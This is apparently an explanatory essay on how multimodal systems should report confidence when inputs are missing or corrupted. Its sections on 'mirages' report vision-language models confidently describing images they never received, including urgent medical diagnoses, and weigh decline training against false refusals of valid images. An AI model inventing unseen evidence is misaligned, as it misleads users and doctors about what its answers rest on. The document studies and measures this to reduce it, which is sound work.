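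The table gives the violating ranking rates for CPM-Nets, which works directly with the available channels, and MIWAE, which reconstructs the missing ones.

| Data | CPM-Nets, before | CPM-Nets, after | MIWAE, before | MIWAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 23.4% | 12.6% | 39.2% | 8.4% |
| Faces | 39.2% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.6% | 3.2% | 33.8% | 30.0% |
| Birds | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.2% | 20.2% |
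| Animals | 44.4% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% |

A third network, MMTM, combines colour and depth images of indoor scenes. Its rate fell from 58% to 47% on one dataset and from 57% to 53% on another. MMTM cannot run with a channel missing, so the researchers added strong noise to the channel instead, and these rates therefore measure the response to a corrupted channel rather than a missing one.

With the penalty, accuracy on complete inputs rose by 0.5 to 4.6 points in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, although many of the gains for CPM-Nets and MIWAE were small compared with the variation between runs. The penalty also made some networks more robust to noise. With the strongest noise in one channel of the bird data, it raised the accuracy of CPM-Nets from 71% to 81%. MMTM gained less than two points under noise and occasionally lost accuracy.

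Ma and colleagues don't report ECE, but they do report how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. This ranking improved in 10 of the 12 combinations after allowing for the higher accuracy.

A low violation rate is weak evidence of calibration, since a system that always reports 90% confidence never breaks the rule. CPM-Nets broke the rule least often on the bird data, where it chose among ten species and was right 87% of the time. But its average logarithmic loss was 2.05, which corresponds to giving the right species a probability of about 13%, compared with 10% for a random guess. The loss was still 2.05 with the penalty.

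### True on average, but not in every case

Ma and colleagues justify the rule with information theory. If Y is the answer, then

H(Y | S) ≤ H(Y | T)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 for a yes-or-no question with even odds. The inequality is a theorem, but each side is an average over all the readings the channels might give:

H(Y | S) = Σₛ P(S = s) × H(Y | S = s)

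It allows a particular reading to increase the uncertainty, as long as other readings reduce it by more.

Suppose two witnesses, Anna and Ben, saw a traffic light that was equally likely to be red or green. Anna is right 90% of the time and Ben 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree in 74% of cases, when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). When they agree, they are right with probability 0.72 / 0.74, or 97%. In the other 26% they disagree, and Anna is right with probability (0.9 × 0.2) / 0.26, or 69%.

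| Ben's answer | Share of cases | Confidence with both witnesses | Confidence with Anna alone | Entropy with both | Entropy with Anna alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Anna | 74% | 97% | 90% | 0.18 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Disagrees | 26% | 69% | 90% | 0.89 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Average | | 90% | 90% | 0.36 bits | 0.47 bits |

Adding Ben's testimony to Anna's lowers the average entropy from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, as the theorem requires. But when they disagree, the correct confidence is 69%, in Anna's answer. Removing Ben's testimony raises that to 90%, and removing Anna's instead leaves 80% confidence in Ben's answer. They disagree 26% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated reasoner has a violating ranking rate of 26%, higher than six of the ten "before" rates in the table of networks.

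Average confidence is 90% with or without Ben, because Anna's answer remains the more likely one even when he disagrees. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that, in general, the support someone expects from new evidence must exactly balance the expected counterevidence. Here agreement adds 7.3 points in 74% of cases and disagreement subtracts 20.8 points in 26%, so the expected gain and expected loss are both 5.4 points. A system that raised its confidence after agreement but didn't lower it after disagreement would be overconfident by 5.4 points on average.

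On average, though, an ideal reasoner's confidence cannot rise when it loses a channel. A calibrated system's average confidence equals its accuracy, and losing a channel cannot make an ideal reasoner more accurate. Developers can check whether a system follows this rule for each channel.

The 90% for Anna alone is correct only if Ben's absence has nothing to do with what he would have said. A system that discards his testimony whenever he disagrees with her and then reports 90% is overconfident, because Anna is right in only 69% of those cases. A car makes the same mistake if it discards camera data for contradicting the radar and then reports the radar's usual confidence.

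### Where the rule is a law

With linear sensors and Gaussian errors of known size, removing a sensor never reduces the reported error, as in the earlier inverse-variance example. Marzullo's fused interval also cannot shrink if the permitted number of faults f stays the same, because any point that lies in at least n − f of the n intervals still lies in at least n − f − 1 of the remaining n − 1.

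The Gaussian result assumes that disagreement contains no information about the size of the errors. In the earlier fog example, a car that allowed for a 10% chance of fog reported an error of 2.6 m when its camera and lidar differed by 6 m. With the camera alone, it would report 2 m, so even this simple Bayesian system breaks the rule once its model includes a possible fault.

### Penalizing drops below a single channel

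*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to networks that recognize actions in short video clips. The two main channels are the video and its optical flow, the pattern of motion between frames. Each channel has its own classifier, and another classifier uses both. The paper defines "confidence degradation" as the combined classifier being less confident than at least one of the single-channel classifiers.

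Such drops were more common among wrong answers than right ones on all four datasets, by 22 to 52 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that conflicting or ambiguous channels cause both the drops and the errors. They then train the network with a penalty on the drops:

½ × [max(0, conf₁ − conf) + max(0, conf₂ − conf)]

Here conf is the fused confidence, and conf₁ and conf₂ are the confidences of the separate channels. The network can reduce this penalty by raising the fused confidence or by lowering the confidence of the separate channels. The ordinary training loss discourages raising the fused confidence on wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues expect the separate classifiers to become less confident. Their measurements support this. On the HMDB51 dataset, the video classifier's average confidence on wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.46. The fused confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.63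 on wrong answers and rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96, on right ones. Liu and colleagues report the separate classifiers' confidence only for wrong answers, so it is unclear whether these classifiers also became underconfident when they were right.

The full method adds artificial conflicts by swapping blocks of features between the channels, and trains the network to be less confident on these mixed examples. The table compares the full method with ordinary training. The last two columns show how many wrong answers pass a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the right ones.

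| Dataset | Excess of drops among errors | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, full method | Errors accepted, ordinary | Errors accepted, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 32 points | 0.883 | 0.920 | 52% | 42% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 23 points | 0.765 | 0.793 | 77% | 72% |
| HAC | 52 points | 0.893 | 0.915 | 67% | 39% |
| Kinetics-600 | 22 points | 0.873 | 0.890 | 61% | 56% |

Accuracy rose slightly on all four datasets. For labeling each part of a scene using camera and lidar data from recorded drives, AUROC rose from 0.800 to 0.845. On HMDB51, the penalty alone gave an AUROC of 0.903 and feature swapping alone gave 0.906. Training the network to be less confident when channels conflict therefore helped about as much as penalizing the drops in confidence that conflict causes.

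### A fault or a warning?

The same entropy inequality holds on average, not in every case, so Liu and colleagues are wrong to cite it as grounds for calling a drop in fused confidence "theoretically inconsistent". In the witness example, Anna and Ben's combined confidence falls below Anna's alone in 80% of the cases where the combined answer is wrong, but in only 20% of those where it is right. This 60-point gap is larger than the gap on any of the four video datasets, even though the reasoner is perfectly calibrated. The link between drops and errors is therefore what we would expect if the drops were useful warnings.

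Hiding the drop in confidence when the witnesses disagree could do harm. Suppose a system must hand a decision to a person whenever its confidence is below 80%. The calibrated reasoner hands over the 26% of cases in which the witnesses disagree, and these include 80% of its errors. A reasoner that obeyed the rule by reporting 90% for disagreements would never hand over a decision. It could instead obey by reporting at most 69% for either witness alone, but then it would be underconfident by at least 21 points when only Anna testified and by at least 11 points when only Ben did.

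AUROC would not reveal the overconfidence. It is 0.80 for the calibrated reasoner and stays at 0.80 if confidence is 90% instead of 69% when the inputs disagree, because confidence is still higher when they agree. ECE would rise from 0 to 0.054. The AUROC improvements that Liu and colleagues report therefore don't show whether their penalty makes the fused confidence too high when inputs disagree.

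Ma and colleagues argue that the rule should hold even if the removed channel is noisy, since a network that loses confidence because of noise is treating the noise as meaningful. This is right for noise that the network can detect. If Ben were known to be guessing, the confidence would stay at 90% whatever he said. But an image in which glare hides a van may look like a normal image of an empty road. If the radar then detects a vehicle, the car has no way to determine which channel is wrong, so its confidence should fall. Dempster's rule has the opposite fault, since conflict between channels never raises the reported ignorance above that of the better channel.

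### The rule as a training aid

The best defence of the penalty is that trained networks are not ideal reasoners. Ma and colleagues trained MMTM repeatedly from different random starting points and compared the violating ranking rate with a measure of how heavily the network relied on one channel. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.92 on the two datasets. MMTM's rates of 57% and 58% also look too high for honest disagreement, because two independent witnesses who are each right at least half the time disagree in at most half of cases. (Channels that provide finer evidence than a yes or no could exceed that limit.)

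A penalty can be useful even if the rule behind it is sometimes false, because the ordinary training loss still rewards correct probabilities and limits the damage. In Ma and colleagues' tests, confidence hardly changed on complete inputs but fell when a channel was missing, which is an improvement if the network was overconfident about incomplete inputs. Turning the penalty off for wrong answers helps only partly, because a calibrated reasoner would still incur it whenever Anna was right and Ben was wrong, which is 18% of all cases.

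There is little direct evidence on calibration. SimMLM's low ECE supports using comparisons between more and fewer inputs during training. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware multi-modality learning for eye disease screening*, added a penalty like Liu and colleagues' to a network that grades glaucoma from photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. On 100 cases with clean images, the new method's ECE was 0.150 and their earlier method's was 0.170. With noise in the photographs, the figures rose to 0.350 and 0.368. Zou and colleagues also changed the fusion formula, so the small improvement may not come from the penalty. With or without noise, the new method's ECE was close to its error rate, as it would be for a network that always reported near-certainty.

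An experiment could separate faults from useful warnings by using data for which the correct confidence is known. Moayedikia's artificial problem, which has five classes and four channels, is a good starting point. Each class has a fixed centre in every channel, and each reading is the true class's centre plus Gaussian noise, so Bayes' rule gives the exact confidence for every input and every combination of channels. The noise would probably have to be stronger than in the original for the channels to disagree often enough.

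Researchers could train the same network with and without the penalty and check, for each violation, whether the exact confidence also rises when the channel drops out. If the penalty corrects faults, it should remove only the violations where the exact confidence does not rise. If it also removes the others, the network will become overconfident when channels conflict or underconfident when it has only one. With real data, where the exact confidence is unknown, they could compare confidence with accuracy separately for agreeing channels, conflicting channels and each channel alone. For Anna and Ben, the correct figures would be 97% when they agree, 69% when they disagree, 90% for Anna alone and 80% for Ben alone.

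## Should a missing input be filled in?

A patient's scan is missing. Judging from the symptoms, there is a 60% chance that it would have shown a fracture. The hospital's classifier, which can't run without a scan, is right 95% of the time whether or not the scan shows a fracture. It therefore puts the probability of a fracture at 95% if the scan shows one and 5% if it doesn't.

One option is imputation, which puts the likelier scan in place of the missing one and continues as if it were real. The classifier then reports a 95% probability of a fracture. The other option is marginalization, which averages the classifier's answers over the scans that the patient might have had:

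0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

Among many such patients, 59% would have a fracture, so the system that fills in the scan is overconfident by 36 points. In general, for an answer y, available inputs x and a missing input v,

p(y | x) = Σᵥ p(y | x, v) × p(v | x)

Imputation keeps one term of this sum and gives it all the weight.

Estimation theorists marginalize over a missing sensor reading by leaving that sensor's factor out of Bayes' rule. This has the same effect as averaging over every reading the sensor could have given, without having to compute the sum. A network trained with modality dropout can also learn the average directly.

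### The case for filling in

Both methods give the answer "fracture" here, which is right 59% of the time, so a test of accuracy would show no difference. But their answers would differ if the likelier scan left the probability of a fracture at 40% and the other raised it to 99%. The average would then be 64%, which gives "fracture", while filling in the likelier scan would give "no fracture".

Imputation lets a network built for complete inputs keep running when an input is missing. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) adds this ability to existing networks that detect objects from cameras and lidar, without retraining them. Its module stores features from the last six frames of each channel. If the lidar drops out, the module predicts the current lidar features from the stored ones, and the detector uses the prediction instead. The module also estimates a variance for each location in the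 predicted features, and it gives uncertain locations less weight when it combines the two channels.

Four detectors were tested on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, with each channel deleted at random. The table gives mean average precision without and with the module.

| Detector | Nothing missing | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
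| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 → 68.7 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |

At the highest rate, both channels are missing in about a quarter of frames, and the detector can use only the stored features for those frames.

Removing the variances lowered the score at the highest rate by only 1.4 points for UniBEV and 1.0 point for CMT. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the detectors' confidence was right, and there are reasons to doubt it. The module's weights depend only on how uncertainty differs between locations, so raising it by the same amount everywhere does not change them. During a long outage, the module also has to predict from its own earlier predictions, although it was trained to predict only from real features. Unlike a Kalman filter, it has no mechanism that makes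 its variances grow with each missing frame.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Conformal Distillation for Enhancing Missing Modality Robustness* (2024), predict a distribution instead of a single guess. They train a "teacher" network on complete inputs and a "student" network on inputs with channels missing. Earlier methods of this kind made the student reproduce the teacher's features exactly, which is impossible if the missing channel carried information that the others lack. Here the student outputs a mean and a variance for each feature, and learns to assign high probability to the teacher's features for the same class and low probability to those for other classes. Another part of the loss keeps the distances between examples similar to the teacher's. "Conformal" refers to this preservation of distances, and the method does not guarantee coverage.

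The method was tested on CeFA, a collection of faces recorded in colour, depth and infrared, where the task is to distinguish live faces from fakes. Its error rate, averaged over the seven possible combinations of channels, was 22.6%, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method and 31.0% for a variant that matched the teacher's features exactly. The gain was largest with all three channels present, where the error rate was 14.4% against 21.6% for the best competing method, and was less than one point with infrared alone. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better training in general, and less from better handling of missing channels.

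Chen and colleagues report error rates but not calibration. They consider it an advantage that the student's outputs are closer to 0 and 1 than the teacher's. With infrared alone, the student was wrong about 35% of the time, so outputs close to 0 or 1 would be badly overconfident.

### When the absence is evidence

The figure of 59% for the missing scan is correct only if the chance that a scan is missing doesn't depend on what it would show. Suppose that, among patients with these symptoms, doctors scan 90% of those whose scan would show a fracture and 40% of the others. Scans are then missing for 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. For a patient without a scan, the chance that a scan would have shown a fracture falls from 60% to 20%. The correct average is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%, and the answer changes to "no fracture".

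In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when it is safe to ignore why data are missing. Data are missing at random, in his sense, if the chance of a value being missing depends only on values that are available. A scanner that breaks down on random days meets this condition. So does a rule that only patients over 50 get a scan, if their ages are recorded. The doctors' decisions in the example don't meet it, because they were based on something that predicts the scan result but isn't in the data.

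Sensors often fail for reasons that matter. Suppose lidar returns vanish half the time in fog and 2% of the time otherwise, and there is fog 5% of the time. After a lost return, the probability of fog is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.57

Losing a lidar return should also lower confidence in the camera, because returns are lost more often in fog. Suppose the camera is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% in fog. It might then be right 93% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time when a lidar return is lost. A system that fills in the lidar data from earlier frames, when the air was still clear, discards this evidence of fog.

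Li and colleagues deleted channels regardless of the weather, so the remaining channel in their test was as good as usual. Modality dropout has the same limitation. To learn what a missing channel indicates, a network needs the presence mask as an input and real failures in its training data.

### Mirages

Vision-language models can fill in an entire missing image without being asked. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an image the model never received and shows no sign of doubt. Their Phantom-0 test has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. They sent models the questions without the images or any further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

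The frontier models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and average mirage rates were above 60%. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting detail. An instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' rates to 90–100%. The companies' own chat applications detected the missing image more often, but not when the prompt stated there was one attachment.

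Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. The diagnoses varied from run to run, as they would if the model filled in a different image each time. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Conditions that need urgent treatment, such as heart attacks and melanoma, came up often. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the experiment resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting the image.

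Mirages can also be accurate. On six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1, for example, answered 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images and 76% with them. Some of this is luck, since random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Clues in the text account for much of the rest. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model with no vision on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

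GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. In MMMU-Pro, it did better without this warning in 23 subject categories and worse in five. The researchers infer that a model which behaves as though it has an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. But they tested only one model and one wording, so there could be a simpler explanation, such as that the model may reason less carefully when told to guess. In either case, developers who want high benchmark scores have little incentive to make a model admit that an image is missing.

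### Later models

Some newer models flag a missing input much more often. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and gave the questions to 28 models. Only 9.2% of the responses noted the missing image and withheld an answer. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of the other responses.

| Model | Declined because the image was missing | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Accuracy when it did not decline |
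|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% | 38% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% | 27% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 32% |

Claude Opus 5.5 declined for this reason in 3.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in none, though safety filters blocked some of the Claude models' answers.

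Not all of the other 91% of responses were mirages. The prompt included a request for an answer, the text sometimes contained useful clues, and a guess with a warning about the missing image counted as an answer. The 9.2% is therefore not comparable with the Phantom-0 rates.

Declining to answer lowers a model's score. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were about equally accurate with images, but without them Argon scored 11 points higher because it almost always answered. When Astra answered, it was right more often than Argon, so it may have declined mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

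### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way these models learn. The usual training loss rewards the right answer to a question about an image. They prove that the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model overall by exactly

I(A; V | Q)

Ignoring the image V raises the loss by the amount of information V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the text already makes one of two answers 95% likely, this increase is at most 0.20, compared with up to 0.69 if the text gives no clue. Training therefore does little to make the model use the image when the answer is easy to guess from the text.

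The training data also contain no questions with an absent or mismatched image, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then averages over the images that its training data make likely:

p(a | q, no image) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q) ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here v* is the most likely image for the question. The sum is marginalization, and the expression on the right is imputation. The two are close only if one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, or if all the likely images lead to the same answer. For the missing scan, marginalization gives 59% and imputation gives 95%. It is also an assumption that the model averages over images, since the training loss doesn't imply it. Such averaging would help explain the alarming diagnoses, because collections of medical images mostly contain cases that someone found noteworthy.

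Their training method has two stages:

1. The model's projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use, learns to match each question to its own image among five candidates.
2. The language model sees each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. It learns to answer the first and decline the other three.

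They applied this to ten open models in 15 training runs and tested the results on 1,000 new questions. The mirage rate over the three kinds of invalid image was between 0.450 and 0.882 before training and between 0.029 and 0.181 afterwards. An AI judge scored the answers and counted too many as mirages compared with human labels, so the true rates are probably lower. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four runs were as follows.

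| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage rate | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong, different kind | Mirage rate | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage rate | 0.375 | 0.244 |
| Correct | Share declined | 0.026 | 0.148 |

Wrong images of the expected kind, such as another patient's X-ray, remain the main problem. To reject one, the model has to detect that its details don't fit the question, whereas a black image is obvious whatever the question is.

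The second stage seems to account for most of the reduction in mirages. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 0.450 to 0.726, while the second alone reduced it to 0.061 on a separate set of questions. The model also learned to handle only the kinds of failure it was trained on. After training with correct and black images only, it declined every black image but still produced mirages for 92% of the wrong images. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall rate at 0.773, higher than before any training.

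However, the model also declines some valid images. The rate of this false abstention ranged from 0.035 to 0.250 across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which differed only in random seed, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the highest rates. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the rate reached 0.443.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how often images are invalid. If one request in 1,000 has an invalid image, the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B imply about 340 additional refusals of valid images for every mirage prevented. Many of these refusals may do little harm. The model's average accuracy on valid images didn't fall, which suggests it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

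If an image never arrived, a simpler remedy is for the program that calls the model to check for an attachment before sending the question, though this check won't catch a wrong image. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its answers, either by comparing the question with the image, as Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) do in *Detect Before You Leap*, or by reading the model's hidden activations, as in *Mirage Probes* (2026).

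### Calibrated answers with a false account of their evidence

Calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy, regardless of where the answers came from. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images. If it had reported 48% confidence in each answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, even if every answer had begun with "The image shows".

The source of an answer matters when someone combines it with other evidence. Suppose a patient's symptoms make a fracture 80% likely, and a model given only the written symptoms reports 80% but describes a scan it never received. A doctor who has already considered the symptoms may take the scan as independent evidence. Starting from even odds, the doctor would multiply odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and conclude that a fracture is 94% likely. The correct figure is still 80%, because both opinions rest on the same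 symptoms.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether models can describe what their answers depend on. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only one of two inputs. Each model had to answer, predict what it would answer with both inputs, and judge whether the available input was sufficient. They then supplied both inputs and checked whether the answer changed. The table gives medians across the models and across the two missing-input conditions.

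| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd, from its formula and its graph | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and a diagram | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of three cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In the two mathematical tasks, both inputs contain the same information, so the changes occur because the models have difficulty reading one of them. For films, adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, but a looser criterion still counted 62.9% as changed.

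The gap between predicted and actual changes is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because a model that gives its single best guess can reasonably predict no change every time. The missing scan would overturn the fracture diagnosis in 40% of cases, so the best guess in each case is that it will confirm the diagnosis. The models' claims that the available input was enough are harder to justify. In the film task, a median of 86% of the answers that changed had come with such a claim.

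Claims of insufficiency were rarer, and their usefulness depended on the task. When a model made one about a film, its answer changed in a median of 78% of cases. Flagging films at random would work almost as well, since 70% of all film answers changed. On the driving questions, the median was 100%, compared with 29% for all answers. The claims were a useful warning there, although this result rests on only 55 questions, of which a typical model flagged about nine.

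## Can a system tell that its own input has gone bad?

Separate thresholds and learned weights help only if something detects that a channel has failed. Researchers who train networks to weight their own inputs mostly expect a good network to detect damage from the input itself, much as a person notices that a photograph is blurred. Integrity engineers object that a quality estimate computed from a failing channel can fail with it, so they want a check that doesn't depend on that channel.

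### What one channel can reveal

Bayes' rule shows when each side is right. For data z from one channel,

odds of a fault after z = odds before × p(z | fault) / p(z | no fault)

Suppose glare affects 1% of a camera's frames and turns half of those white, while a healthy camera produces a white frame once in 10,000. A white frame then raises the probability of glare from 1% to 98%, so the camera's own data are enough to detect the fault. In other frames, glare hides a van and leaves what looks like an empty road. If a healthy camera is just as likely to produce that image as one affected by glare, the probability of glare stays at 1%. A larger network or more training can't change this, because the image contains no evidence of which case produced it.

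Data from another channel can change the estimated probability of glare. Suppose the radar returns an echo in 30% of cases where glare made the road look empty, and in 2% of cases where the camera is healthy. An echo then raises the probability of glare to 13%.

Many faults lie between these extremes. Any detector that uses only the one channel obeys the limit

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + D

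where D measures how much faulty data differ from healthy data, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.1, a detector with false alarms on 1% of healthy inputs can catch at most 11% of faults.

Systems also miss faults that are obvious in the data, as Qwen2-VL-2B did in severe low light. A brightness check would catch that fault, but developers can't add a similar check for a fault that leaves the data looking normal.

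### False satellite positions

Since late 2023, civil aircraft near conflict zones have received false satellite signals, mostly from military units defending against drones. This has been a large, unplanned test of whether aircraft systems can detect bad input. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024) reports 41,000 affected flights in one month of 2024.

Airliners broadcast their position about twice a second, along with an integrity category that gives the radius within which the aircraft should be. According to EASA, the European aviation regulator, category 11 means within 7.5 m and category 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles (37 km). The receiver calculates this category from the same signals as the position. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation Using ADS-B Data* (2026) explains that the category can therefore stay normal during spoofing, because the receiver treats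 the false signals as genuine. Integrity monitoring doesn't help if the false signals all agree.

The paper describes an independent check by Aireon, a company that uses satellites to pick up the broadcasts. Several satellites receive each message at slightly different times, and the differences give the aircraft's position without GPS. The check flags an aircraft if this position is more than about three nautical miles (5.6 km) from the one the aircraft broadcasts. The table gives the paper's three cases, with Aireon's own summary of the broadcast integrity data on a scale of 0 to 14.

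| Flight | False position | Integrity score | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing at Lima, August 2024 | Lined up with a parallel runway that was not in use | No drop like that from jamming | Flagged twice |
| Near Townsville, Australia, September 2024 | Two jumps, lasting 15 and 30 seconds | Fell just before the flags and stayed low afterwards | Flagged twice |
| Over Myanmar, July 2025 | More than 3,000 miles away, in airspace that Australia controls | Fell from 11 to below 6, and at times to 0 | Flagged |

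The integrity score fell in two of the three cases, so it has some value. PNT Labs concludes that such figures stayed normal "in many cases" but gives no count. Aireon supplied the data and sells the check. The Lima flags are puzzling because a threshold of 5.6 km shouldn't catch a shift to a neighbouring runway. Either the threshold was lower there or the broadcast position moved further than the paper describes.

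Where the score did fall, jamming may be the reason. Jamming often accompanies spoofing, and a receiver can easily detect it because it drowns out the satellite signals. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, describe a flight near Kaliningrad that lost its position, jumped to a false one, lost that too and finally recovered the true one. The jamming alone could cause a warning during such a flight. Felux, Lenders and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Turbulence*, therefore look for low integrity categories to find jamming, but for position jumps, unrealistic speeds and incoherent altitudes to find spoofing.

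Those signs are often obvious. Near the border between India and Pakistan, the false positions moved in circles at about 110 km/h, while an airliner cruises at about 900 km/h. Spoofing also changes the satellite altitude but not the altitude the aircraft gets from air pressure, so the two can be compared. These checks use the channel's own history, the physics of flight or a different instrument, none of which factor into the integrity category.

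Pilots may see a correct position even when their aircraft broadcasts a false one. Most aircraft broadcast the satellite position alone, while an airliner's navigation computer usually combines it with data from inertial sensors. According to Felux and colleagues, most passenger aircraft have detected spoofing effectively and excluded the satellite data, though smaller aircraft may have no inertial sensors to compare it with. This is good evidence for independent checks, since systems with a second source detected the same false signal that left the receiver's own figure normal.

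But the second source is not enough. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, warns in its leaflet *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025) that some designs give satellite data precedence. Such an aircraft may adopt a false position even while its inertial and radio positions remain valid.

The damage can also outlast the false signal. A receiver stores data about the satellites' orbits, and if that data is false, it may later calculate wrong positions from genuine signals. OPSGROUP warns that a receiver can appear to have recovered and still give false output hours afterwards, so only a full reset makes it trustworthy. Of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, 10% were still broadcasting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached oceanic airspace. That figure doesn't include any aircraft that had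 a problem but didn't report it.

EASA's July 2026 safety bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, states that no specific cockpit alert indicates whether crews are experiencing jamming or spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming at once, but spoofing may take longer to detect and so poses more risk. The bulletin advises crews to check their position against radio beacons, check satellite time against other clocks, and watch the aircraft's estimated position uncertainty. The beacons and clocks provide independent evidence, but the uncertainty estimate helps only if the aircraft's own calculation has detected the conflict. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the US regulator's updated guide also lists time shifts, position disagreements and false terrain warnings as signs of interference.

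### Signs inside a vision-language model

Developers can look inside a language model for warnings that don't appear in its answer. *Mirage Probes* describes simple classifiers, called probes, that use a model's hidden activations to predict whether its answer about an image relied on the image. The researchers asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, medical and academic questions with and without the images. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said that it couldn't answer.

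A question's topic and wording could reveal its label, so the researchers also had each question rephrased four times. They paired versions of the same question, about the same image, that had received opposite labels. The results below come from training on these pairs and testing on balanced data, where guessing scores 50%. Each range covers both models and three sets of questions, separately and together.

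| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words of the answer | 45–67% |
| Activations with the image | 57–81% |
| Difference between activations with and without the image | 71–97% |

The activations therefore contain some information that the words don't. But a probe that is right 57% of the time is a poor alarm, and the 81% figure is optimistic because it is the best test result among all the model's attention components. The difference probes look much better, but they require a second run without the image. Their accuracy may also be partly due to the labels, which came from comparing the same two runs.

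All the images in this experiment were intact, so the probes test whether a model ignored a good image, not whether its activations would reveal a bad one. The researchers found no usable signal in the part of the model that processes the image before the language model receives it. That makes sense if a mirage depends on how the model combines the image with the question.

Miah and colleagues tested a probe on only two kinds of bad images, blank and mismatched. Fitted to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations, it distinguished matching images from mismatched ones with an AUROC of 0.903 at its best layer and 0.813 at an untuned layer. This is good evidence that a model's activations can indicate when an image is wrong. However, the probe needs access to those activations, and developers must refit it for each model.

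### Checking the image against the question

Their main method works from outside the model. It uses CLIP, a separate network that converts images and text into comparable vectors, and decides whether to release an answer in four steps:

1. Simple pixel statistics reject images that are black or contain only noise.
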